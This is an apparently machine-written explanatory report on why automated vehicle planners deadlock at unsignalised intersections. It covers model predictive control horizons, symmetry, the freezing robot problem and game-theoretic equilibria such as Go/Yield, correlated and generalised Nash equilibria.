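# Gridlock between progress-seeking vehicle planners at unsignalised intersections

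## What a planner must decide at an intersection without signals

An unsignalised intersection is a road junction without traffic lights, where drivers or planning software must determine which vehicle goes first. Human drivers use priority rules, glances and small changes of speed. An automated vehicle relies on its motion planner, the software that computes where the car should be over the next few seconds. When two automated vehicles meet at an intersection, both may brake, block each other's way and remain stopped. Researchers call this gridlock.

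The smallest case has two cars, one driving north and the other west, in lanes that cross. The lanes largely fix their paths, so the main choice left to each car is its speed. In *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks* (2026), for example, every vehicle follows a ready-made path and the coordination software sets only its acceleration. *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (Costa, Cerrito and colleagues, 2026) describes the car's decision as whether to stop and wait for the others to pass or to cross because the way will be free in time.

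Suppose a northbound car and a westbound car are each 4.5 metres long, travel at 5 metres per second and are 20 metres short of a shared patch of road 4 metres across. Each would enter the patch after 4 seconds and clear it after 5.7. If the northbound car slows to an average of 3.5 metres per second, it reaches the patch just as the westbound car leaves (ignoring any safety margin), and neither has to stop. If both cars slow to 3.5, both arrive at 5.7 seconds and still conflict.

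When a planner chooses a speed, it also chooses the vehicle's place in the passing order, the sequence in which vehicles use the shared road. Speed can vary continuously, but the number of possible orders is finite: two for two cars, and 24 for four cars that all need the same patch of road. *Optimization-based Coordination of Traffic Lights and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (2025) describes the full problem as a search for the order and the trajectories together. Because that search is hard, some researchers fix the order first, for example by first come, first served, and then optimise only the trajectories.

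Identical cars with identical software tend to make the same adjustment, like the two that both slowed to 3.5. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys robots that meet at doorways, corridors and crossings. It points out that a symmetric encounter has several equally good solutions. Unless something breaks the symmetry, the robots can get stuck or oscillate.

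### Conflict zones

A conflict zone is the stretch of road where two vehicles' paths cross or merge, and only one vehicle can safely occupy it at a time. A junction may have several. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (Farina, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) divides the middle of its intersection into four squares, and a central controller assigns non-overlapping time slots for each square. Without such a controller, each car has to work out for itself whether it would be in a conflict zone at the same time as another car.

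*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) gives a method that needs only positions and velocities. The planner extends each vehicle's current heading as a straight line and finds the point where the lines cross. If the required clearance is $d$ and the lines meet at angle $\alpha$, the contested stretch reaches $d/\sin\alpha$ to either side of that point. Dividing the distances to the two ends of the stretch by the vehicle's speed gives the times at which it would enter and leave, its occupancy interval. The vehicles conflict if their intervals overlap; otherwise, the intervals already give a passing order. Shallow merges are awkward because the contested stretch is longer and takes longer to clear. It reaches $2d$ each way at 30 degrees, compared with $d$ at a right angle.

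### Planning a little way ahead, again and again

To judge whether the intervals will overlap, a car needs to forecast where the other vehicles will be over the next few seconds. The simplest way is to assume that every vehicle will keep its current speed and direction. Costa and colleagues do this, arguing that such a simple model is enough when the planner updates the forecast every cycle. Other planners use learned prediction models, and connected cars can send each other their plans.

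The planner then has to turn the forecast into a speed. A common method is model predictive control (MPC), in which the planner optimises a plan for a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. Peters (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, gives two reasons for this approach. A trip may last minutes or hours, which is too long to plan in full detail. Any model of the world is also only approximate, and a car that keeps replanning from what it observes can correct for its own errors.

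Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, whose work on gridlock is central to what follows, have each car solve a problem of this form (in slightly simplified notation):

$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Big(\|z_k - z_k^{\text{ref}}\|^2_Q + \|u_k\|^2_{R_1} + \|\Delta u_k\|^2_{R_2}\Big) + V(z_N, \hat z_N)$$

subject to

$$z_{k+1} = f(z_k, u_k), \qquad \|p_k - \hat p_k\| \ge d_{\min}, \qquad \text{limits on } z_k,\ u_k,\ \Delta u_k.$$

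Here $z_k$ is the car's state at step $k$, which includes its position and speed, and $u_k$ is its control input, such as acceleration and steering. Planning starts from the car's latest measured state. The sum is the running part of the objective and penalises straying from a reference trajectory, large inputs and abrupt changes of input, weighted by the matrices $Q$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The constraints require the car to obey its dynamics $f$, stay within its physical and legal limits, and keep its position $p_k$ at least $d_{\min}$ away from the other car. A hat marks values from the forecast.

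After solving this problem, the car applies the first input, discards the rest, measures its state, takes a new forecast and solves the problem again. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a step lasts 0.1 seconds and $N$ is 10, so each plan covers one second. The problem is infeasible when no trajectory satisfies all the constraints, for instance because the car is already too close and too fast. A separate safety controller then has to take over and brake.

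### What lies beyond the plan

At 5 metres per second, a one-second plan covers only 5 metres, while settling who goes first may take several seconds. The last term in the objective, the terminal cost $V$, therefore has to stand in for everything that happens after the planned stretch. It scores the state that the car reaches at the end of that stretch.

Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, compares model predictive control (MPC) with the chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it searches some moves ahead and scores the position it has reached. In MPC, the search is over accelerations and steering angles, and the terminal cost scores the state at the end of the search.

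A good score would come from a value function, a function that estimates how well things will turn out from a given state. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021) defines it as the expected total of future costs, with later ones discounted, under a given way of choosing inputs. The ideal terminal cost would be the optimal value function $V^*$, the one that goes with the best possible choices. Leaving out the discount, it satisfies the Bellman equation

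$$V^*(z) = \min_u \{\ell(z,u) + V^*(f(z,u))\},$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of a single step. In words: the value of a state is the cost of the best next step plus the value of wherever that step leads. A planner that had $V^*$ could look one step ahead and still act optimally, because the function already accounts for the rest of the journey. Computing it exactly is out of reach for most problems with continuous positions and speeds. There are exceptions, such as linear dynamics with a quadratic cost, but usually engineers approximate the function, and often, according to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they learn it from data.

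The effect of this term on a car's behaviour is easiest to see close to the conflict zone. Suppose the northbound car is 6 metres short of the zone and travelling at 5 metres per second. One second later it could be 1 metre short at the same speed or, after firm braking, 2.5 metres short at 2 metres per second. If the terminal cost counts only distance travelled, the first state scores better. That ranking is right if the zone stays empty, but badly wrong if the westbound car is about to enter, because no ordinary car can stop from 5 metres per second in 1 metre. A useful value function for a crossing therefore needs the states of both cars as input.

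### Safe but stuck

In the optimisation problem above, keeping clear of the other car is a constraint that every acceptable plan must satisfy. This corresponds to safety, the absence of collisions. Getting across only affects the objective, and corresponds to liveness, the property that every vehicle eventually gets through. Two cars that stay stopped bumper to bumper for ever satisfy safety but not liveness.

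A deadlock is a state in which each vehicle waits for or blocks another, so that none moves. Computer programs can lock up in the same way when each holds something that another needs. Since 1971, computer scientists have used a list of four conditions that must all hold for this to happen, and the list applies fairly well to cars. Only one car can use the conflict zone at a time. Each car keeps the stretch of road it occupies while it waits for the road ahead, and nobody can take that stretch away from it. The cars also wait for one another in a circle, with the last waiting for the first.

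Sinhmar and colleagues name two forms of deadlock among moving vehicles: mutual yielding, and freezing, where a vehicle judges every forward motion to be unsafe. They also warn that a series of moves can end in a deadlock even if each move is safe when the vehicle makes it. Kim and colleagues mention that robotaxis in American cities occasionally freeze to avoid a collision. In a livelock, all the vehicles keep adjusting, for example by creeping forward together and braking together, but none gets through.

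Traffic engineers use "gridlock" to mean queues that spread from intersection to intersection until they block a whole street network. The planning papers use it to mean a deadlock at a single intersection. Kim and colleagues, for example, record gridlock when both vehicles are in a stalemate and cannot continue on their routes. In this report, "gridlock" has the narrower meaning.

### Whose progress counts, and who reacts to whom

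Researchers commonly sort encounters between vehicles by the vehicles' objectives, and Kim and colleagues give the usual three kinds. In a competitive setting the goals conflict, as in a two-car race, where one car's lead is the other's deficit. In a cooperative setting the vehicles share an objective, which for two connected cars at a crossing might be the total distance they have covered. In a non-cooperative setting each vehicle pursues its own interest without collaborating, though these interests can partly coincide, as when two strangers at a crossing both want to get home without a crash.

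Whether a planner rewards only its own car's progress is separate from whether it treats the other car's motion as fixed, even though that car will react. In the usual arrangement, predict-then-plan, the planner first forecasts everyone else's motion and then plans as if that forecast were fixed. Peters objects that such a planner cannot represent its own influence, because the forecast leaves out how the others will respond to what the car does next.

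A planner can model how the other car will react without giving weight to that car's delay, and it can give weight to the delay without modelling the reaction. A purely selfish planner may predict reactions very well, and edge forward because it expects the other car to brake, or hold back because it expects the other car to go regardless. A planner that weighs both cars' delays equally may still treat its forecast of the other car as fixed, whatever it does itself. If two planners of this second kind meet at an intersection and each forecasts that the other will go, both wait.

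One remedy is to compute both cars' plans in a single optimisation. This makes the plans compatible, but, as Peters points out, all the vehicles must share one objective, which rules out strategic behaviour such as nudging or blocking. A game-theoretic planner gives each vehicle its own objective and lets each plan depend on the others. It must then find an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no vehicle can gain by changing only its own plan, which is generally harder than solving one optimisation problem.

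Predict-then-plan remains in use for a practical reason, which Kim (2026) explains in *Towards Scalable Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving*, a dissertation that extends the 2025 study. Making the forecast independent of the car's own plan avoids a circular dependence in which the planner needs each to compute the other. Sinhmar and colleagues reply, in effect, that this dependence is real. A neighbour's response may depend on an action the car has yet to choose, so two cars that each predict before acting can settle on conflicting passing orders. Bertsekas makes a related comparison with chess, where AlphaZero trains against an opponent who fights back, whereas ordinary MPC is closer to playing a fixed opponent whose moves one can predict perfectly.

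The baseline planner that Kim and colleagues use for comparison is a good illustration of how the two properties interact. Its terminal cost, the maximum-progress cost, is

$$V_{MP} = -(s^i + \hat s^{j}),$$

where $s^i$ is the distance that the planner's own car will have covered by the end of the plan and $\hat s^{j}$ is the forecast distance of the other car. On paper this is a cooperative objective, since it rewards the progress of both. But $\hat s^{j}$ comes from the forecast, and the planner treats the forecast as fixed. The second term is therefore a constant, which has no effect on the speed that the optimisation selects, and the car drives exactly as it would if only its own progress counted.

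## How planners that maximise progress bring each other to a standstill

Since the forecast term in the maximum-progress cost, $V_{MP} = -(s^i + \hat s^j)$, is a constant for car $i$'s planner, the slope of the cost in the car's own progress is the same everywhere:

$$\frac{\partial V_{MP}}{\partial s^i} = -1.$$

Each extra metre lowers the cost by one unit, even if it puts the car across another car's path. The cost also doesn't depend on the car's speed at the end of the plan, so reaching a given point at 5 metres per second has the same cost as reaching it at 1. When Kim and colleagues plot $V_{MP}$ over position and speed, the contours are straight lines throughout the run.

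Suppose instead that the optimisation included the other car's response. The slope would then be

$$\frac{dV}{ds^i} = -\Big(1 + \frac{ds^j}{ds^i}\Big).$$

If advancing one more metre makes the other car brake and lose three metres, $ds^j/ds^i$ is $-3$ and the slope becomes $+2$, so holding back now lowers the cost. $V_{MP}$ does not include this effect of one car's action on the other car's outcome. Without it, only the collision constraint and the running penalties on hard or jerky driving can hold the car back, and the constraint has no effect until a plan reaches its limit.

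### From a clear road to full braking

Kim and colleagues simulate two cars that start from rest. One drives straight from south to north (route SN). The other comes from the east and turns left towards the south (route ES), crossing the first car's path. Both use the same planner with $V_{MP}$ and have a top speed of 5 metres per second.

Each car receives the other's planned trajectory without delay and uses it as its forecast, although the other car may change that plan when it replans a tenth of a second later. Poor prediction is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the standstill.

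At first, the one-second plans end well short of the conflict zone, so they contain no collision and each planner's best option is to accelerate. In a similar run reported in the paper, where the car going straight comes from the north and the two routes merge, both cars are doing 3.5 metres per second after 4 seconds. The cars replan ten times a second, and for several seconds each new plan satisfies the collision constraint.

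By the time the plans first reach the conflict zone, the cars are moving too fast for any inputs to keep them at least $d_{\min}$ apart at every step of the next second, so the planning problem becomes infeasible. At 6 seconds the safety controller applies maximum braking. Both cars stop, and the collision constraints then prevent either from continuing.

Infeasibility and gridlock are not the same event. In the merging run the safety controller also had to step in at 6 seconds, but Kim and colleagues do not describe the outcome as gridlock. In a third run, with one car going straight north and the other straight west, the cars did end up gridlocked. (How often this happens depends heavily on the manoeuvre, as the test results will show.)

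### Five metres of road

Some arithmetic shows how a car can discover a conflict too late. At top speed, the ten-step plan covers 5 metres of road. Assume that the planner may brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle. The stopping distance is then

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{5^2}{2 \times 2} = 6.25 \text{ metres}.$$

A car travelling at top speed is already 1.25 metres too close to stop in time when a stationary obstacle first comes within its plan.

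A plan of duration $T$ covers $vT$ metres, so the car can stop within that distance only if $T \ge v/2a$. With these numbers, $T$ must be at least 1.25 seconds, which takes 13 steps instead of ten. If the car can brake at 3 metres per second squared, it stops in 4.2 metres and ten steps are enough, provided full braking is available at once. But the planner also limits how quickly the inputs may change, which lengthens the stop.

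Now take two such cars on straight roads that cross at a right angle. Both are $x$ metres short of the crossing point and travelling at 5 metres per second, and their centres must stay at least 5 metres apart. The distance between their centres is $\sqrt{2}\,x$. A plan to continue at constant speed for one second first violates the constraint when both cars are about 8.5 metres from the crossing point, because it would bring them to about 3.5 metres from it. If both then brake at 2 metres per second squared, they stop 2.3 metres short of the crossing point, with only 3.2 metres between their centres. The planner must therefore run out of plans that satisfy the constraint before the cars stop.

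A common precaution in MPC is to require every plan to end in a state from which the vehicle can still stop safely. Kim and colleagues' planning problem has no such requirement. Adding one would probably prevent the emergency, because the cars would start braking sooner, but it would not necessarily get them across the intersection.

### Why the stopped cars stay stopped

Suppose the northbound car stops $a$ metres short of the crossing point and the westbound car stops $b$ metres short. If the northbound car drives through while the westbound car waits, the distance between them shrinks to $b$ when the northbound car reaches the crossing point. The northbound car can therefore pass only if $b \ge d_{\min}$, and the westbound car can pass only if $a \ge d_{\min}$.

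With a required distance of 5 metres, two cars that each stop 4 metres short of the crossing point are safely 5.7 metres apart, but each is a metre too far forward to let the other pass. On this simplified geometry, any pair of cars that stops at equal distances between 3.5 and 5 metres from the crossing point satisfies the collision constraint, with each car completely blocking the other. Better brakes do not prevent this. If the cars in the example above had braked at 3 metres per second squared, they would have stopped about 4.4 metres short, still within that range.

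Replanning then reproduces the standstill every tenth of a second. Each car receives a forecast in which the other stays put, so it can at most creep forward to the 5-metre limit. Backing up a little would clear the way for the other car, but even where the speed limits allow reversing, $V_{MP}$ penalises each metre given up by one unit and, because the forecast is fixed, includes no reward for the progress the other car could then make. If the emergency stop has left the cars closer than $d_{\min}$, no plan satisfies the constraints, and the safety controller keeps them where they are. Whether a small disturbance could get them moving again is a question of stability, discussed later with controllers designed for that purpose.

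### Lengthening the plan

In the dissertation, Kim tests whether a longer plan alone prevents the deadlock at the same crossing, with one car going straight and the other turning left. The cars still deadlock with plans of up to 40 steps, but both get through with plans of 100 steps, or ten seconds.

Planning 100 steps ahead lets both cars pass, but it takes much more computing because the optimisation problem grows with the number of steps. The straight-going car goes first, whereas in the solution of the corresponding game the left-turning car does. Kim judges the 100-step order to be worse for the two cars' combined progress. The likely reason, from the slope argument, is that $V_{MP}$ still gives no weight to the delay that one car's choice causes the other, even though a longer plan contains more of the encounter.

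The test covers one crossing from one set of starting positions, so it does not show that 100 steps are enough in general. Kim and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that predict-then-plan can still run into infeasibility and gridlock at this intersection with a longer horizon.

The failure at 40 steps is harder to explain than the failure at ten. At top speed, 40 steps cover 20 metres, more than three times the stopping distance in the example. According to Kim, plans of up to 40 steps do not include the conflict zone, so the planner commits to conflicting trajectories. That is plausible for the first plan, which starts from rest and covers only about 7 metres in four seconds if the cars gain speed as they did in the merging run.

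But the cars keep replanning as they drive. Two seconds into the run, a four-second plan extends to the sixth second, when the ten-step planner needed emergency braking. At the same rate of acceleration, the cars would be moving at less than 2 metres per second at the two-second mark and could stop within a metre. Stopping distance alone therefore cannot explain a deadlock under those conditions.

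### Two cars that make the same correction

Kim's other explanation is symmetry. When both cars run the same planner with $V_{MP}$ from symmetric starting positions, they behave symmetrically. Both accelerate towards the intersection, and neither accounts for its effect on the other. A longer plan gives each car more time to respond but does not make their responses differ. If both slow by the same amount four seconds ahead, they only postpone the conflict.

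$V_{MP}$ adds the two distances, so for identical cars in mirror-image positions, "you first" and "me first" have the same total, and the cost cannot break the tie. *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno, 2025) describes the same weakness in an earlier robot controller. That controller rewarded robots for passing each other decisively on either side, which is of little use if both robots may commit to the same thing. Because left and right scored equally, the robots could switch back and forth between them.

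Gridlock cannot require perfect symmetry, however, because the cars also gridlock in the SN–ES run, where one goes straight and the other turns. In one of the eight manoeuvres that Kim and colleagues tested, the baseline gridlocked from all 100 randomly drawn pairs of starting positions, which were unlikely to be exact mirror images. It seems to be enough that neither car is far enough ahead to clear the conflict zone before the other arrives.

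How far ahead is far enough? *LIVEPOINT* (2025), a method for preventing deadlock between robots, provides a way to calculate it. Take two robots of length $l$, both at distance $d$ from the point where they would collide and both moving at speed $v$. If one changes its speed to $\zeta v$, it needs $(d+l)/(\zeta v)$ seconds to get its whole length past that point. The other arrives after $d/v$ seconds. The first robot is clear in time only if

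$$\zeta \ge 1 + \frac{l}{d}.$$

For cars 4.5 metres long, a speed advantage of 22.5 per cent is enough to settle which goes first when they are 20 metres from the junction. At 5 metres, one car has to go almost twice as fast as the other. A short horizon therefore makes symmetry harder to break, because planners that ignore the conflict until it enters a one-second plan have missed the chance to break it with a small difference in speed.

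The form of the objective suggests another reason why 40 steps might fail and 100 succeed, though this is inferred, not measured. A car that yields benefits only once the other has cleared the conflict zone and it can cross in turn. If the plan ends before then, slowing down early only reduces the distance covered. The best-scoring plan therefore brings the car as close to the conflict zone as the constraint allows, where two cars can block each other. A ten-second plan can contain the whole exchange, so a car that slows early and rolls through behind the other gets further than one that rushes up to the junction and stops. The horizon would then have to cover the time needed to take turns, which is much longer than the time needed to stop. Small differences between the routes might also matter more over ten seconds, which could explain why the straight-going car goes first.

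Longer horizons can even create a standstill when a planner guards against everything another vehicle might do. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) discusses planners that keep clear of the other vehicle's reachable set, which is everywhere that vehicle could get to. This set grows with time, so with a long enough horizon it blocks every way forward. The paper gives the example of a slow vehicle that might stay in its lane or move into the next one. A human driver knows that whichever lane the vehicle takes, the other will be open, but a planner that must avoid every position the vehicle might occupy has no room left.

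### Waiting at the edge

The cars in the $V_{MP}$ run ended up too far forward to let each other pass. Cars can also stop at the edge of the junction, each far enough back for the other to cross, and still not move. In the right-angle example, $a$ and $b$ are then both at least 5 metres. Either car could cross immediately without a collision if the other stayed put, whereas when cars block each other inside the junction, one of them has to back up or steer around the other.

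$V_{MP}$ is unlikely to leave two cars waiting at the edge of the intersection for long. If the forecast shows the other car standing still and the road is free, the slope of $-1$ makes driving off the best plan. But both planners choose this plan at the same time, and the cars may well roll forward until they are blocked inside the intersection. Waiting at the edge is more typical of cautious planners, which forecast that the other car will or might go and find no safe way across.

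The best-known form of this standstill is the freezing robot problem, which *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described for robots moving through crowds. When the surroundings are too complex, the planner classes every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 press report about four driverless Waymo robotaxis in a stand-off in San Francisco.

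An obvious suspect is uncertainty. If the forecast for each pedestrian spreads out over time, the predicted positions soon fill the room. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this is not the root of the problem, because a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions. If the planner knows the path $\bar z^k$ that each of $n$ people will take, the cost of a robot path $f^R$ is simply

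$$J(f^R) = c(f^R, \bar z^1, \dots, \bar z^n).$$

The planner treats people's paths as fixed and has to route the robot through the remaining space. Each additional person leaves less space, so the best available path gets worse until there may be no acceptable path at all, even though real people would have made room. Trautman gives the example of a group walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. The planner sends the robot on a long detour around them, although they would have been willing to let it through.

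As with $V_{MP}$, better forecasts cannot supply the missing response: at the intersection, the baseline had the other car's own plan and still failed.

Planners also can't solve the problem by assuming that everybody will get out of the way. Trautman rejects a model in which people react to whatever path the robot chooses, because it treats the robot as able to control the crowd, which would make it aggressive and possibly dangerous. The model in Trautman's thesis instead predicts the robot's and the people's paths jointly, with each making some room for the others. In tests in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with 488 runs in total, a planner without this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the most complete version of the joint model. Pedestrians make room of their own accord, however, while a second copy of the same planner does so only if its software leads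 it to.

A robot's caution can be a problem even if the robot never stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues for a broader definition of the problem that includes an automated vehicle creeping across an intersection, as well as overaggressive behaviour such as merging too quickly into a stream of pedestrians. It cites experiments in which performance was already three times worse at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. Literal freezing began only at 0.55, so counting complete standstills would miss much of this decline.

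In *ALGAMES*, Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021) simulated a car merging from a ramp into a line of three cars on a crowded highway. Their baseline planner predicted that every other car would continue straight ahead at constant speed, then planned around those predictions. In runs from 100 different starting states, the merging car froze 85 per cent of the time, finding no gap and waiting for all three cars to pass. When the planner instead computed all the cars' trajectories together as a game, the car merged into a gap in 96 per cent of the runs. Only the merging car froze in these simulations, so it could join once the highway traffic had passed. If two cars at a junction each wait for the other to pass, both may stay stopped.

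Cars that compute each other's reactions can still end up waiting for each other. In another test, Le Cleac'h and colleagues had two cars each solve the merging game separately, and deliberately started the two calculations from very different guesses. The cars' solutions disagreed in about a third of 100 cases. In one, the ramp car planned to merge behind the highway car, while the highway car planned to let it in ahead. That disagreement disappeared within 0.2 seconds as the cars replanned, and only two of the 100 cases remained unresolved. A disagreement can end because one of the two merging orders stops being feasible as the cars move. When a disagreement persisted, each car typically kept to its own solution. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest that a car should then estimate which solution the other is following and switch to it.

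## The game at the crossing and the choice of who goes first

When the two cars simulated by Le Cleac'h and colleagues disagreed about the merging order, each had found a different valid solution to the same game. Two cars at a crossing face the same problem, as a game with only two moves shows.

Suppose a northbound and a westbound car each choose once between Go and Yield, without seeing the other's choice. If only one goes, it loses nothing, and the car that yields loses 3 points for the delay. If both yield, each loses 5, because both wait and still have to settle who goes first. If both go, each loses 20 for a collision or an emergency stop inside the junction. The numbers are illustrative. The table lists the northbound car's payoff first.

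| | Westbound goes | Westbound yields |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound goes | −20, −20 | 0, −3 |
| Northbound yields | −3, 0 | −5, −5 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If the westbound car yields, the northbound car gets 0 by going and −5 by yielding, so it should go. If the westbound car goes, the northbound car gets −20 by going and −3 by yielding, so it should yield. The same holds with the cars swapped. The game therefore has two pure equilibria (equilibria with definite moves), one in which the northbound car goes first and one in which the westbound car does. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either car would gain 5 points by going.

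The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes work that models uncontrolled intersections this way, as a game of chicken. The name fits only loosely, because a driver who swerves in chicken does better if the other swerves too, whereas a car that yields at this crossing does better if the other goes and clears the junction. The broader term is an anti-coordination game, in which the players do well only by making different moves.

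### Leaving the choice to chance

Let $p$ be the probability that the other car goes. Going then has an expected payoff of $-20p$, and yielding has an expected payoff of

$$-3p - 5(1-p) = -5 + 2p.$$

The two are equal when $p = 5/22$, or about 23 per cent. Below that, going is the better choice; above it, yielding is.

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives an example in which an automated vehicle approaches a parent and daughter about to cross the road. This game also has two pure equilibria and one in which the players randomise. The vehicle does best in the equilibrium where it keeps its speed and the family waits. But if the family steps out anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family, so even a low probability of this makes keeping speed a poor choice.

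If both cars at the crossing go with probability 5/22, neither can gain by changing its own odds, because Go and Yield have the same expected payoff. This is the game's mixed equilibrium. It leads to the following outcomes:

$$P(\text{both yield}) = \left(\tfrac{17}{22}\right)^2 \approx 0.60, \qquad P(\text{one goes}) = 2 \cdot \tfrac{5}{22} \cdot \tfrac{17}{22} \approx 0.35, \qquad P(\text{both go}) = \left(\tfrac{5}{22}\right)^2 \approx 0.05.$$

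In the mixed equilibrium, each car's expected payoff is about −4.5. With an agreed order, the car that goes first gets 0 and the car that yields gets −3, an average of −1.5. Even a car that always yielded would therefore do better than in the mixed equilibrium.

If the cars drew again after each double yield, with the same odds every time, they would soon end the standstill, but both would go in about one encounter in eight. A single coin toss visible to both cars works much better. If heads means northbound first and tails westbound first, exactly one car goes every time, and each gets −1.5 on average. Neither car can do better by departing from the result, because a car assigned to yield can expect the other to go. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and a traffic light works in much the same way.

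### Why identical planners make the same move

Most motion planners do not toss coins. They are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same plan. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, set out what follows when two such planners meet. Let $s = (s_1, s_2)$ be the joint state of the two cars and let $\tau$ swap them, so that $\tau(s) = (s_2, s_1)$. The cars' strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are identical if each car does the same thing whenever it sees the same situation from its own seat:

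$$\sigma_1(s) = \sigma_2(\tau(s)).$$

In a symmetric position, swapping the cars leaves the state unchanged, $\tau(s) = s$, so $\sigma_1(s) = \sigma_2(s)$. Both cars go or both yield, but each pure equilibrium requires one car to go and the other to yield. Remembering earlier moves doesn't help, because after two identical moves the cars' histories are still mirror images and the same argument applies at the next step.

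Qi and colleagues studied the problem after news reports that several automated vehicles from the same company had blocked one another at narrow unsignalised intersections and in car parks. They attribute this to the vehicles' identical strategies, which is plausible, but they inferred it from the reports rather than from examining the software.

The proof covers only exact symmetry, which is rare on a road. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that two agents with identical strategies can coordinate as long as they are never in the same state. In principle, one car being half a metre closer is enough for them to coordinate, if the software uses that difference to decide who goes first. The maximum-progress cost does not use a small lead in this way, so the baseline planners could also gridlock from unequal starting positions.

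Replanning can also cause a livelock, in which both cars keep switching to the same choice. Suppose both start by yielding, and each then picks its best reply to what the other has just done. If they revise their choices at the same time, both switch to Go, then both switch back to Yield, and so on. If they revise one at a time, the northbound car switches to Go and the westbound car keeps yielding because it has no reason to change.

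A convention can give priority to the car that arrives first, or to the one that comes from the right, even if that difference doesn't affect the payoffs. Game theorists call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry. Once each car predicts that the other will follow the convention, it does best to follow it too, because the car that should yield would lose 17 points by going and the car that should go would lose 5 by yielding. The opposite convention would work equally well.

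Game theory's more general criteria for choosing among equilibria do not help here. Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium that is better for everyone, but each car prefers a different one. In a game of this size, risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating, and that product is $5 \times 17 = 85$ for both. Any criterion that treats the cars alike must produce a tie, because the equilibria are mirror images.

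One way to resolve the gridlock is to let one car choose first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. If the leader goes, the follower's best reply is to yield, which gives the leader a payoff of 0. If the leader yields, the follower goes and the leader gets −3. The only outcome is therefore that the leader goes and the follower yields. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), the right equilibrium model depends on whether an interaction is closer to simultaneous negotiation or sequential commitment. A car already entering the junction has committed, but when two cars arrive together, neither has, so a leader must still be chosen. Qi and colleagues point out that two cars with the same software might each claim priority.

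### From two moves to whole trajectories

Real planners choose accelerations over several seconds. In the Go/Yield game, a car may also choose to drive into a collision and lose 20 points, whereas a motion planner normally treats collisions as forbidden. The plans open to one car then depend on the other car's plan. The matching solution concept is the generalised Nash equilibrium (GNE), which Evens, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2021), in *Learning MPC for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, define for traffic. Write $u^i$ for car $i$'s plan, $u^{-i}$ for the other car's plan, $J^i$ for car $i$'s cost and $\mathcal U^i(u^{-i})$ for the plans that car $i$ can carry out without breaking a constraint. A pair of plans $\bar u$ is a GNE if, for each car,

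$$J^i(\bar u^i, \bar u^{-i}) \le J^i(u^i, \bar u^{-i}) \quad \text{for every } u^i \in \mathcal U^i(\bar u^{-i}).$$

In words: given what the other car is going to do, no plan still open to this car would cost it less.

The collision constraint applies to both cars at once, unlike limits on acceleration or steering, which apply to only one. It rules out certain pairs of plans without specifying which car has to change. If the northbound car enters first, the westbound car has to wait, and vice versa.

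This is also why several equilibria exist. The pairs of plans that take both cars across without a collision fall into two separate groups, northbound first and westbound first. On fixed paths, no series of small adjustments leads from one group to the other without passing through a pair that collides. Each group has its own best plans, and in a symmetric encounter these are mirror images. The difficulty remains when cars choose times instead of moves. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (2018) proves that its two-car game always has at least one pure equilibrium, but there are often several, and some suit one car better than the other. If the cars act on different equilibria, their combined actions may not be an equilibrium.

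A standstill can also be an equilibrium. Suppose the northbound car has stopped 3 metres short of the crossing point and the westbound car 4 metres short, which puts them exactly the required 5 metres apart. As in the earlier standstill, neither can do better by changing its plan alone. In the Go/Yield game, two waiting cars are never in equilibrium because either can go, but once the cars have rolled too far forward, the shared constraint prevents either from going. A GNE therefore satisfies safety but does not guarantee liveness.

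Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, built a planner that makes the choice between equilibria explicit. An outer search extends the vehicles' joint trajectories step by step. For each candidate, an inner search looks for a cheaper trajectory that one vehicle could take while the others keep to theirs. If it finds one, the candidate is not an equilibrium and the planner discards it. Among the equilibria that remain, the planner returns the one with the lowest overall cost. For two vehicles at a four-way crossing, that cost is

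$$J = \alpha J^1 + (1-\alpha) J^2.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, vehicle 1 crosses while vehicle 2 waits. Below 0.5, vehicle 2 crosses first. At exactly 0.5, the two mirror-image orders score equally, so vehicle 1 presumably goes first because of an arbitrary tie-break in the search. Both planners would also have to label the same car as vehicle 1. If each planner gave that label to its own car, both cars would go.

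Engle and colleagues also tested what happens when vehicles follow different equilibria. When each vehicle carried out its own trajectory without replanning, most cases ended in a collision. They then had each vehicle solve the game again at every step and choose the equilibrium that was best for itself. Almost all the scenarios still led to a collision, including a highway merge and an overtaking manoeuvre on a two-way road, though the researchers give no exact counts.

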